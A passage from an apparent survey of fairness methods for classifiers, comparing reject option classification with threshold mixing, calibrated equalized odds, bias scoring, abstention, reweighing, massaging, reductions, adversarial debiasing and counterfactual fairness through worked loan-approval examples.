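The result depends on the changes being random. If a random 40% of the women who repaid are wrongly recorded as defaulters, the other 60% are still a representative sample of women who repay. Any classifier therefore has the same true positive rate for women on the biased records as on the correct ones. A classifier that refused all women would have a true positive rate of zero for them, so to equalize the rates it would have to refuse all men as well. Men are the advantaged group and their labels are reliable, so refusing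 them all would cause many errors if they are numerous.

Equalized odds works when the only problem is that people are missing from the data, but not when labels have been changed. The women wrongly recorded as defaulters make a good classifier's false positive rate look too high, so the best classifier seems to violate the requirement.

Blum and Stangl's conclusion that statistical parity fails for both kinds of bias is too pessimistic for changed labels. Approval rates do not depend on the recorded labels, so changing labels cannot make a classifier with equal approval rates appear to violate parity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* gives conditions under which parity recovers the best classifier. If that classifier makes no errors and nobody is missing from the data, the condition is r × ν < 0.5, which always holds when the disadvantaged group is a minority.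 Blum and Stangl's objection is stronger when people are missing. In their example, half of the women with the favourable label are missing, and a perfect classifier approves half of the men but only a third of the women in the data.

These results support reject option classification's use of group-specific thresholds. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* uses the fact that the most accurate classifier satisfying equal opportunity or parity applies a group-specific threshold to the score. Reject option classification also requires the thresholds to be equally far from 0.5, which the theory does not.

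The theory contradicts the argument for reject option classification in another respect. Blum and Stangl assume that bias is equally likely to change the label of an outstanding applicant and a borderline one, whereas Kamiran and colleagues assume that it changes only borderline labels. This difference determines which fairness requirement works. The loan officers in the earlier example approved women with a merit above 55 and men with a merit above 45. A classifier that copies them exactly makes no errors on their records, so it has a true positive rate of 1 for both groups and satisfies equal opportunity. The method that recovers the best classifier from random label errors would therefore reproduce this discrimination in full. Statistical parity would reveal it, provided that men and women have the same distribution of merit.

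The theory also offers no guarantee for uncertain cases, where reject option classification changes decisions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* extends the result on equal opportunity to more realistic data, in which people's chances of repaying vary continuously. It compares the equal-opportunity classifier with one that may leave uncertain cases undecided, and the two agree on the cases that the second one decides. For scores in the middle, the theorem does not determine who should get a loan.

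Bias that acts repeatedly is harder to undo, for example when a bank trains each new model on decisions influenced by the previous one. Suppose each round flips 20% of the remaining favourable labels in the disadvantaged group, with r = 0.5 and e = 0.1. Under Blum and Stangl's condition, equal opportunity can still recover the best classifier after nine rounds but not after ten. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* also warns that these models of bias are too simple to represent historical bias faithfully.

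Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested the same kinds of bias in practice on four real data sets, including Adult and German Credit, and one artificial one. They removed up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's favourable or unfavourable examples from the training data, or changed up to 90% of its favourable labels, giving 110 settings in total. They then tested nine fairness methods, including AIF360's version of reject option classification, on unchanged test data.

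Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias increased, and an ordinary logistic regression was often fairer. Sharma and colleagues name three methods that remained stable, all of which reweight training examples. Reject option classification is not among them. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang designed it for bias in borderline decisions, whereas Sharma and colleagues changed labels at random. But a bank that has only its own past decisions will usually not know which kind of bias they contain.

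## Other ways of adjusting predictions after training

A bank with reliable records of who repaid can aim for equal error rates across groups, which reject option classification does not control. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust any trained classifier's predictions to meet this criterion, called equalized odds. The bank needs past outcomes to set up the adjustment, but afterwards it needs only each applicant's score and group.

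### Equalized odds by mixing thresholds

Each group has its own set of attainable error rates. The 300 fictitious applicants from the beginning all have scores of 0.8 or 0.2, so the bank has only three rules to choose from:

| Rule | Advantaged group: false positive rate, true positive rate | Disadvantaged group: false positive rate, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
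| Approve scores of 0.8 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.077, 0.571 |
| Approve everyone | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The bank can also reach any point between two of these rules by choosing between them at random. If it tosses a coin for each advantaged applicant to choose between the first and second rules, that group's rates are 0.10 and 0.40.

To find the best pair of rates that both groups can share, the bank takes five steps:

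1. It plots the pair of rates that each threshold gives in each group, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis.
2. It joins the outermost points with straight lines. These mark the highest true positive rate the group can reach at each false positive rate.
3. It takes the lower of the two groups' lines, because both groups must be able to reach the chosen point.
4. It picks the point on this lower line with the fewest expected errors, or the lowest cost if one error is worse than the other.
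5. It works out which two thresholds to mix in each group, and how often to use each.

In the example, the two lines that matter are

advantaged: true positive rate = 4 × false positive rate

disadvantaged: true positive rate = 0.536 + 0.464 × false positive rate

They cross at a false positive rate of 0.152 and a true positive rate of 0.606. The advantaged group reaches this point if the bank applies the usual threshold to 76% of its members (0.152/0.20) and refuses the rest outright. In the disadvantaged group, the bank applies the usual threshold to 92% and approves the other 8% outright. The earlier equalized odds example uses these random shares. Expected errors rise from 60 to 78.

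Two fixed thresholds, such as those of reject option classification, can equalize both error rates only where the two groups' ROC curves cross. Choosing between thresholds at random removes this limitation. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, a classifier that is better than guessing can always be turned into an equalized-odds classifier that is also better than guessing. Equal opportunity is easier to reach because, if the scores are continuous, it needs only one fixed threshold per group and no randomization.

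Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the scores are the best possible estimates from the features and the group, no other classifier that satisfies equalized odds is more accurate, however its developers trained it. To see what the criteria cost, they used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided into four groups by race, and a hypothetical lender that profits from applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting:

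| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds is expensive for the lender because it has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group for which the scores are least informative. The percentages are only illustrative because Hardt and colleagues counted a person as defaulting once a payment on any account was 90 days overdue, which is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

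Because the method uses only scores, groups and outcomes, it cannot distinguish between two cases that Hardt and colleagues describe. In one, the score uses a feature such as the language spoken at home, which reveals a person's group but otherwise has no bearing on repayment. In the other, the score measures wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between the groups. Many people would call only the first score discriminatory, but the method corrects both in the same way.

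### Fairlearn's threshold optimizer

Fairlearn's threshold optimizer automates these steps. It computes the results of every possible threshold for each group, then compares the groups' curves at each value on the horizontal axis, which is the false positive rate for equalized odds and the approval rate for statistical parity. It picks the point with the best objective value, weighting each group by its size. If that point lies between two thresholds, the optimizer chooses randomly between them.

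In the earlier program, the developer only has to change the constraint to `"equalized_odds"`. Unlike the 2012 rule, the optimizer accepts any number of groups, so a bank could give each combination of sex and race its own threshold.

Because some predictions are random, the same applicant can be approved on Monday and refused on Tuesday. Fairlearn lets the developer pass a whole number, `random_state`, to make the results reproducible. This works well for a large batch of applicants. But if a bank handles them one at a time, each call with the same number produces the same random draw, so a rule that should approve 76% of certain applicants would approve all of them or none.

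### Calibrated equalized odds

Mixing thresholds produces a yes-or-no decision, but some users need a score. A loan officer or a judge may want to read that score as a probability, which requires calibration. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) looked for the closest approximation to equalized odds that keeps scores calibrated within each group.

They define error rates for scores instead of decisions. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people who default, and the generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people who repay. For the 300 applicants these are:

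| Group | Generalized false positive rate | Generalized false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Disadvantaged | 0.246 | 0.457 |

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that imperfect calibrated scores cannot equalize both rates when base rates differ, so the bank has to equalize only one of them, or a weighted sum of the two.

Suppose it chooses false negatives, which are higher in the disadvantaged group. If it can't improve the scores of that group, it has to make the other group's scores less informative. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen advantaged applicants with the group's base rate, 0.50. If everyone in the group received this score, the rate would be 0.50, so the share of people who must receive it is

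(0.457 − 0.320) / (0.500 − 0.320) = 0.76

The scores are still calibrated, since half of the people now scored 0.50 repay. But the bank has discarded its information about three quarters of the advantaged group, and no disadvantaged applicant has a better score than before. The gap in false positive rates has also grown, from 0.07 to 0.21.

Pleiss and colleagues raise the first two objections themselves. They also prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error rates, assuming that the original scores cannot be improved. On the COMPAS data, the method could not equalize false positive rates, because even giving every white defendant the base rate would not have made their scores uninformative enough. They conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to look for a compromise.

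Equal rates for scores also do not guarantee equal rates for decisions. In the example, a bank that approves only applicants with scores above 0.5 would refuse everyone with the replacement score. The true positive rate of the advantaged group would fall from 0.80 to 0.19, compared with 0.57 in the other group. The method suits people who use the scores themselves. Reject option classification does not help them because it changes only labels.

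### The most accurate rule under statistical parity

Reject option classification is meant to equalize approval rates between two groups, and it moves both thresholds equally far from 0.5. Does this equalize the rates with the smallest loss of accuracy?

Let N be the number of applicants, and let π_A and π_D be the shares in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Approving an applicant with score p instead of refusing them changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2p, which is negative for scores above 0.5. Each additional approval also widens the gap in approval rates by 1/(Nπ_A) if the applicant is in the advantaged group, or narrows it by 1/(Nπ_D) if they are in the disadvantaged group.

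To compare errors with the gap, the bank puts a price λ on the gap and minimises

expected errors / N + λ × gap

It should approve an applicant whenever this makes the total smaller. For the two groups, this means

advantaged: (1 − 2p)/N + λ/(Nπ_A) < 0, so p > 0.5 + λ/(2π_A)

disadvantaged: (1 − 2p)/N − λ/(Nπ_D) < 0, so p > 0.5 − λ/(2π_D)

The bank then raises λ from zero until the gap is as small as it wants. No other rule with the same gap can have fewer expected errors. If one did, its total would be lower, and these thresholds already give the lowest total.

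*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the same thresholds from a more general theorem, which also covers equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. One printed version of its formula for statistical parity leaves out the 2 in the denominator that the general theorem includes.

If the groups are equally large, the thresholds are 0.5 − λ and 0.5 + λ, and reject option classification is optimal, but it is not optimal if the groups differ in size. When the disadvantaged group makes up 20% of applicants, its threshold should move four times as far as the other group's, because each approval in the smaller group changes that group's rate four times as much. In the German Credit data, only 37 of 1,000 applicants are coded as citizens, the advantaged group, so their threshold should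 move 26 times as far as the other group's.

For example, suppose 200 women and 800 men apply. The women's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 and the men's between 0.2 and 1, and all the scores are calibrated. At the usual threshold, the bank approves 37.5% of women and 62.5% of men. Both of the following rules close the gap:

| | Reject option classification, θ = 0.6 | Most accurate rule |
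|---|---|---|
| Threshold for women | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Threshold for men | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Women who gain a loan | 25 | 40 |
| Men who lose a loan | 100 | 40 |
| Approval rate in both groups | 50% | 57.5% |
| Expected extra errors | 12.5 | 8 |

The symmetric rule makes over 50% more extra errors and refuses 60 more men. AIF360's version could produce the better thresholds with a centre of 0.44 and a margin of 0.10, but its search maximises balanced accuracy, so it may select different values.

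Zeng and colleagues also proved that each further equal reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. In the example, halving the gap adds two expected errors, and removing the other half adds six more. A bank that accepts a small remaining gap can therefore avoid many of the added errors.

All of this assumes that the scores are accurate. If they are calibrated within each group, the resulting rule is guaranteed to be the best one the bank can derive from them, according to *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022). When many people share a score, the bank may also have to approve a random subset of those exactly at the threshold, as *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) points out.

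### Flipping decisions by a bias score

What if the bank does not know an applicant's group? Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, use an estimate instead. A second classifier predicts the probability that an applicant belongs to each group, and the bank computes

bias score = effect on the gap / confidence

The confidence is |2p − 1|, the number of expected errors that changing the decision would add. The effect is how much the change would help to close the gap. For an approved applicant it is

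P(man | features)/P(man) − P(woman | features)/P(woman)

and for a refused applicant it is the same quantity with the opposite sign. The bank reverses every decision whose bias score is above a cut-off, which it chooses on validation data. The rule thus changes the decisions that close most of the gap per error. In this example, half of all applicants are women:

| Score | Usual decision | Probability of being a man | Effect | Confidence | Bias score |
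|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | approve | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.70 | approve | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.55 | approve | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.45 | refuse | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.45 | refuse | 0.9 | −1.6 | 0.1 | −16 |

With a cut-off of 10, the bank refuses the first applicant and approves the fourth. If it knew everyone's sex, the probabilities would all be 0 or 1, and the same cut-off would give thresholds of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men. Reject option classification is therefore a special case of this method when the groups are of equal size.

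Because the bank does not ask applicants for their group, it treats them according to the group they resemble, so a woman whose record looks typical of men may lose a loan under a rule that is supposed to help women. The second classifier also needs enough data. On COMPAS, with 5,278 people in total, the gaps Chen, Klochkov and Liu measured on test data were well above their targets.

For equalized odds, each applicant has two bias scores, one for each error rate, and the bank reverses decisions according to a weighted sum of them. There is therefore no single ranking of applicants from least to most biased. When Chen, Klochkov and Liu tightened the permitted gap from 0.15 to 0.01 on artificial data, some decisions reversed under the looser rule were no longer reversed.

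Lohia and colleagues calculate a different bias score by subtracting the score a woman received from the score she would have received as a man. Their method changes only the decisions about disadvantaged applicants with the highest bias scores. Unlike AIF360's version of reject option classification, it needs no past outcomes. But if the classifier does not use the protected attribute, the bias score is always zero, so the method cannot identify which decisions to change.

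*Fairness Theatre* (2026) adapts both methods to a vendor's predictions about which students are at risk. For Lohia and colleagues' method, it uses a surrogate model to estimate how a prediction would change with the student's group. It also treats the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, which is risky because the smallest group may not be disadvantaged. In the German Credit data, for example, this rule would select the 37 citizens.

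### Leaving some cases to a person

In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen add two conditions to the older idea of handing uncertain cases to a person. The bank sets the share of each group that the classifier must decide, and approval rates among the decided cases must be equal across groups. The classifier makes as few errors as possible on those cases while meeting both conditions.

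The twelve applicants from the earlier example show how this works. Suppose a loan officer has time for two women and two men. The best solution is:

| | Refuse | Loan officer | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.30 | 0.41, 0.44 | 0.48, 0.55, 0.80 |
| Men | 0.35 | 0.53, 0.57 | 0.62, 0.70, 0.90 |

The classifier approves three of the four women and three of the four men it decides on. The undecided band is lower for women than for men, whereas reject option classification uses the same critical region for both groups. The expected error rate on the eight decided cases is 33%, compared with 36% for the original classifier on all twelve and 38% for reject option classification at θ = 0.565. The automatic decisions are more equal and more accurate because someone else decides the hardest cases.

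Neither condition involves outcomes, so the bank can set the bands using only scores and groups. This helps when one group is small, because the bank can collect more records from that group without waiting years to see who repays. Schreuder and Chzhen prove that with enough such data the conditions nearly hold even if the scores are poor, although poor scores still cause errors. They also cite research in which using the same confidence limit for everyone widened the gap in error rates between groups. Setting the share of undecided cases for each group guards against this.

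The loan officer's decisions can still make approval rates unequal. Suppose the classifier decides 80% of the cases in each group and approves half of those, and the officer then approves 70% of the remaining men and 30% of the remaining women. The overall approval rates are 54% for men and 46% for women. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that the people who take over are accurate and fair, and warn users not to overlook this assumption.

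### Work from 2025 and 2026

A bank may want to meet several fairness criteria at once. Exact equality between groups on all of them is usually impossible, but small gaps may be attainable. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) let the bank set a tolerance for each criterion. They then directly choose true and false positive rates that are achievable for each group, and look for thresholds that produce these rates while changing as few decisions as possible.

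Most criteria turn into simple linear conditions on the two rates. The exception is the positive predictive value, which is a ratio, so Jiang and Dobriban try a series of target values. With a target of 0.75 and a tolerance of 0.10, the value has to be between 0.70 and 0.80 in both groups. For a group with a base rate of 0.35, the lower limit means

0.35 × TPR ≥ 0.70 × (0.35 × TPR + 0.65 × FPR)

or FPR ≤ 0.23 × TPR, which is linear again. On COMPAS and on a set of US census data, the method met approximate versions of statistical parity, equalized odds and equal positive predictive value together. The 2012 rule has one setting, θ, and can aim at only one of them.

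*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* gives an exact method for keeping sufficiency. Both groups must have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false omission rate (FOR), the share of refused applicants who would repay. A group's base rate is a weighted average of the two, so its approval rate has to be

(base rate − FOR) / (PPV − FOR)

The method finds the pairs of positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR) that both groups can reach and chooses the best pair. In each group, the bank approves everyone above a certain score and a random share of those at that score, and in some cases it also uses a lottery.

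By this formula, the approval rates of the two groups must differ by the difference in base rates divided by PPV − FOR. Because this divisor cannot exceed 1, the approval gap is at least as large as the gap in base rates. The original classifier for the 300 applicants satisfies sufficiency, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FOR of 0.2, and its approval gap is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. A bank that wants a decision to mean the same in every group therefore has to accept unequal approval rates, which reject option classification is designed to remove.

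Lenders often choose among more than two outcomes, such as a low interest rate, a high one and a refusal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the best rule for this case in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*. The classifier gives each outcome a probability, and the method adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the outcome and on the applicant's probable group. The lender then chooses the outcome with the highest total. If a woman's probabilities are 0.38, 0.41 and 0.21, adding 0.05 to the first raises it to 0.43, and she gets the low rate. As with the method of Chen, Klochkov and Liu, the lender doesn't need to know her group when it decides. Reject option classification has no version for three or more outcomes, because a critical region around 0.5 makes sense only for two labels.

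Regulators may also tighten their requirements after a bank has put a model into use. With any of the threshold methods, including the 2012 rule, the bank can respond by changing a number, but the model may be badly suited to the correction because its developers trained it for accuracy alone. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, prepare the model in advance. They first find the boundary the classifier would have if the approval gap had to be zero, then, during training, push the model's internal representation of each applicant towards it. When the bank later permits a larger gap, the thresholds move away from this boundary and past many applicants at once, so accuracy recovers quickly.

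In experiments, this method gave better accuracy at a given gap than adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary model, and it was competitive with methods that require retraining whenever the permitted gap changes. But a bank that buys its model cannot use it, because the model must be prepared for it during training.

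## Changing the data or the training instead

A bank that trains its own model can instead change the training records or the learning procedure. It usually has to retrain the model whenever its requirements change, but most of these methods let it decide about new applicants without knowing their group.

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) require that a classifier make decisions without the protected attribute, because they find it contradictory to use the attribute to make decisions independent of it. They measured how much group-specific thresholds reduced accuracy on census data and regarded the result as an ideal for other methods to approach, but they rejected the thresholds themselves. A year later, Kamiran and other colleagues published reject option classification, which in effect uses group-specific thresholds.

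### Correcting the training data

Suppose the bank's records cover 40 women, 10 of whom have the favourable label, and 60 men, 30 of whom have it. The favourable rate is 25% for women and 50% for men, so the mean difference is 0.25.

*Massaging*, which themis-ml calls relabelling, swaps labels in pairs. Each swap gives one woman the favourable label and takes it from one man. The number of swaps that removes the difference is

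mean difference × women × men / everyone = 0.25 × 40 × 60 / 100 = 6

Massaging uses a ranker to select the six highest-scoring women with the unfavourable label and the six lowest-scoring men with the favourable one, then switches their labels. Afterwards, 16 of 40 women and 24 of 60 men have the favourable label, which is 40% of each group. Massaging relies on the same idea about borderline cases as reject option classification, and mistakes in the ranker's scores affect which records change.

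The swaps keep the total at 40 favourable labels because a bank may have a limited number of loans. If the total did not matter, the bank could relabel ten women and no men. Both rates would then be 50%, with ten changes instead of twelve.

When the bank relabels a woman's old record, she gains nothing herself, but the change affects future applicants who resemble her. These include men if the classifier does not use sex as an input.

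*Reweighing* leaves the labels alone and gives each record a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and label if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. For women with the favourable label, this is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6.

| Records | Actual number | Number if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
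| Women, favourable | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Women, unfavourable | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Men, favourable | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Men, unfavourable | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |

During training, an error on a woman who repaid now counts as 1.6 errors. Reweighing needs no ranker, and everyone in the same row gets the same weight, however strong their application was. It also extends easily to more attributes. With sex and race, each coded with two values, there are eight weights instead of four.

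For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest *sampling*, which changes the number of records in each row to the number in the third column. *Uniform sampling* draws the records at random, with replacement. *Preferential sampling* uses a ranker to find the records near the boundary and changes only those. In the example, it duplicates the six lowest-scoring women with the favourable label and the six highest-scoring men with the unfavourable label. It deletes the six highest-scoring women with the unfavourable label and the six lowest-scoring men with the favourable label.

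### Why parity in the data may not carry over

All these methods guarantee equal rates in the training data, but the bank wants equal rates in its decisions. Suppose the only feature is occupation. All 40 women are clerks, and the men are 30 managers and 30 labourers. The table shows the share of favourable labels in each occupation, which is also the score a simple classifier would give.

| Occupation | Original records | After massaging | After reweighing |
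|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks (40 women) | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Managers (30 men) | 70% | 70% | 61% |
| Labourers (30 men) | 30% | 10% | 22% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier approves only the managers in all three cases, so correcting the data has not changed any decisions. Half the men and none of the women get loans. Massaging made the average score 0.40 in both groups, and reweighing made the averages almost equal (0.40 for women and 0.42 for men), but approval rates depend on what share of each group scores above 0.5.

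The changes may also have little effect on the learning algorithm, since a classifier that averages over many records hardly reacts to a dozen new labels. Kamiran and Calders found that massaging works better with unstable classifiers, whose predictions respond strongly to small changes in the data. When they raised the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19, which makes it more stable, both accuracy and discrimination increased. They say only that training on corrected data makes fairer predictions "likely". With preferential sampling, a decision tree still had a mean difference of 3.32% on the Adult data.

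*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) argues that the problem is trying to find one corrected data set for every learning algorithm, because the right correction depends on how the algorithm uses the data.

One response is to choose the weights for a particular model. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, did this with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights between 0 and 2, trains a model with each set, and measures the model's accuracy and fairness. It then combines and slightly alters the best sets and repeats the process. Across eleven data sets, these weights often gave better trade-offs than the formula, most often when the aim was statistical parity. But the bank has to train a model for every set of weights it tries, so this method loses much of reweighing's simplicity.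 It would not help with the three occupations either, because all the clerks have the same score, and any classifier with a fixed threshold must approve all the women or none.

### Adding a penalty or a constraint

The *prejudice remover*, an in-training method, adds a penalty when predictions reveal the group:

minimise: prediction loss + η × mutual information between prediction and group

The prediction loss measures how poorly the model fits the labels, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Mutual information is

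Σ P(label, group) × log( P(label, group) / (P(label) × P(group)) )

where the sum runs over the four combinations of predicted label and group. The fraction inside the logarithm is the inverse of the reweighing formula, so the penalty is zero exactly when predictions and group are independent.

Bantilan describes a normalized version that runs from 0 for independence to 1 for dependence. If the model approved 25% of the women and 50% of the men, as in the original records, this measure would be only 0.048. A developer therefore cannot easily tell the size of the gap from the penalty. Since the method does not guarantee any particular gap either, the developer has to try several values of η and measure the approval rates each time.

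The original prejudice remover also needs the group of new applicants. According to Zafar, Gomez Rogriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Fair Classifiers*, it trains a separate classifier for each group. They avoid this by training one classifier without the protected attribute and limiting how strongly group membership may vary with the distance d from the decision boundary:

−c ≤ (1/N) × Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) × dᵢ ≤ c

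Here s is 1 for women and 0 for men, s̄ is the average of s, and d is positive for approved applicants and negative for refused ones. For models such as logistic regression, a standard algorithm can find the most accurate solution that satisfies this limit.

But the limit applies to average distances, not approval rates. If the clerks are at −1, the managers at 2 and the labourers at −4, the average is −1 for both sexes and the formula gives zero, yet the bank approves half the men and no women. Zafar and colleagues chose this measure because approval rates are hard to optimise directly, and they found that in practice a lower value usually brings the rates closer together.

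### Reductions

Agarwal and colleagues work with the approval rates themselves. For statistical parity, their method solves

minimise: error rate, subject to |P(approve | group) − P(approve)| ≤ ε for every group

The name *reductions* refers to how it does so, by turning this problem into a series of ordinary training problems:

1. Put a price on each group's deviation from the overall approval rate, starting at zero.
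2. For each person in the records, compute the cost of approval and of refusal. A wrong label costs 1, and the price raises or lowers the cost of approval depending on the person's group.
3. Give each person the cheaper label and a weight equal to the difference between the two costs, then train an ordinary classifier.
4. Raise the price where the classifier still violates the limit, and repeat.
5. For each new applicant, pick one of the trained classifiers at random and use its decision.

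In the occupation example, suppose the price has reached the point where approving a woman costs 0.5 less and approving a man costs 0.33 more. The costs for each occupation, using the original records, are:

| Occupation | Cost of approving all | Cost of refusing all |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 30 − 20 = 10 | 10 |
| Managers | 9 + 10 = 19 | 21 |
| Labourers | 21 + 10 = 31 | 9 |

The best classifier approves managers and refuses labourers, and it does equally well whether it approves or refuses clerks. The method can therefore mix two classifiers, one that approves only managers and one that also approves clerks. If it uses each half the time, it approves half the women and half the men. Expected errors rise from 28 to 38, and no other rule based on occupation achieves parity with fewer errors. Massaging and reweighing could not achieve this result, and the bank does not need to know which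 applicants are women.

The drawback is that chance decides whether a clerk gets a loan. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues offer a *grid search*, which tries many penalties for unfairness and keeps a single classifier. In this example, that classifier would have to favour either men or women by 50 percentage points, or treat everyone alike. Grid search is also practical only for a few groups, because with four groups it already has three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalized odds.

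Reductions guarantee an error rate close to the lowest that any mixture of the available classifiers can achieve within the limit, and the limit also holds approximately for new applicants from the same population. For most types of model, the remaining inaccuracy shrinks with the square root of a group's size, so halving it takes four times as many records from that group. The proof assumes that the learning algorithm in step 3 finds the best classifier for the weighted data, which real algorithms only approximate.

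The parameter ε limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to 2ε, as Defrance and colleagues note. The method also covers equalized odds and equal opportunity, but not calibration or equal positive predictive values, because those depend on which people are approved.

### Adversarial debiasing

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two models together. The *predictor* estimates whether an applicant will repay. The *adversary* estimates the applicant's group from the predictor's output. Training improves the adversary as usual, but it adjusts the predictor both to predict repayment well and to make the adversary's task harder.

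The developer chooses the definition of fairness by choosing what the adversary receives. For statistical parity, the adversary receives only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so the prediction helps it only if it contains information about the group that the label does not. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people who repaid.

Both models learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves a model's parameters a small step against the gradient of its loss. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's own loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's parameters. The predictor moves against

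g − (the part of g in the direction of h) − α × h

Subtracting the middle term removes any part of the step that would help or harm the adversary. The last term then makes the adversary worse, with a strength the developer sets through α.

In a small artificial example, Zhang and colleagues predict an outcome from a group indicator r and a measurement u, which is on average 1 higher when r is 1. Ordinary training gives a score based on 0.7u + 0.7r, and adversarial training gives one based on 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 on the score, the adversarially trained model approves people with u above 0 when r is 1, and above −1 when r is 0. Each group therefore has its own threshold for u, set 1 below the group's average. An in-training method that has access to the group can thus learn the same kind of rule that a post-processing method produces.

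The predictor does not have to receive the group as an input, although it usually does in Zhang and colleagues' version. Predictions are guaranteed to be independent of the group if the best possible adversary can guess the group no better than someone who knows only the groups' sizes. For this to hold, training must settle on a stable solution and the adversary must be powerful enough. An adversary that can learn only linear relationships would leave nonlinear ones in place. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind their convergence proof do not hold in most uses of neural networks, so a bank still has to measure the gap between groups.

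### Removing the group's effect from the features

The additive counterfactually fair model is based on a different definition of fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and had everything affected by group membership changed accordingly. For example, a woman's income might have been higher if she had been a man.

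They show that a prediction meets this condition if it uses only information that group membership does not affect. The additive model obtains such information from each feature's *residual*, which is the actual value minus the value predicted from the protected attribute. If women earn 30,000 on average and men 36,000, a woman with 33,000 has a residual of 3,000 and a man with the same income has −3,000. If being a man would have added 6,000 to the woman's income, she would have earned 39,000 as a man and her residual would still be 3,000. The final classifier learns from the residuals by minimising its usual prediction loss.

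Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to explain why leaving out the protected attribute can be less fair than using it. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one ethnic group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that ignores ethnicity and charges more for red cars overcharges this group. If the insurer took ethnicity into account, it could treat a red car as weaker evidence of aggressive driving for members of this group, who prefer red cars however they drive.

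The additive model's guarantee depends on causal assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm. It requires that group membership affect each feature by adding a fixed amount, and *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) points out that unrecorded common causes can leave the residuals dependent on the group. Even when the average residual is zero in both groups, approval rates may differ. If women's residuals are all between −2,000 and 2,000 and half the men's are above 10,000, a bank that requires a residual of at least 5,000 approves at least half the men and no women.

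Counterfactual fairness can also conflict with equalized odds. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire some women, who then default on their loans because they have no income. A classifier that perfectly predicts repayment satisfies equalized odds but is not counterfactually fair, because these women would have repaid if they had been men.

### Access and retraining

The table compares these methods with reject option classification and the discrimination-aware ensemble. A new target means a different permitted gap.

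| Method | Access the bank needs | Group of new applicants | Suitable models | New target | New protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | training data | not needed | any classifier | swap a different number of labels, retrain | relabel, retrain |
| Reweighing | training data | not needed | models that accept weights | change weights, retrain | reweight, retrain |
| Sampling | training data | not needed | any classifier | resample, retrain | resample, retrain |
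| Prejudice remover | training data and code | needed in the original version | logistic regression | change η, retrain | retrain |
| Additive counterfactually fair model | training data | needed | any classifier that can use the residuals | no setting for this | recompute residuals, retrain |
| Reductions | training data, repeated training | not needed | models that accept weights | change ε, repeat the series | repeat the series |
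| Adversarial debiasing | training data and code | optional | models trained by gradient descent | change α, retrain | retrain both models |
| Reject option classification | scores | needed | models that produce scores | change θ | choose θ again |
| Discrimination-aware ensemble | labels from several classifiers | needed | any classifiers | change the classifiers or the vote threshold | apply the rule to the new groups |

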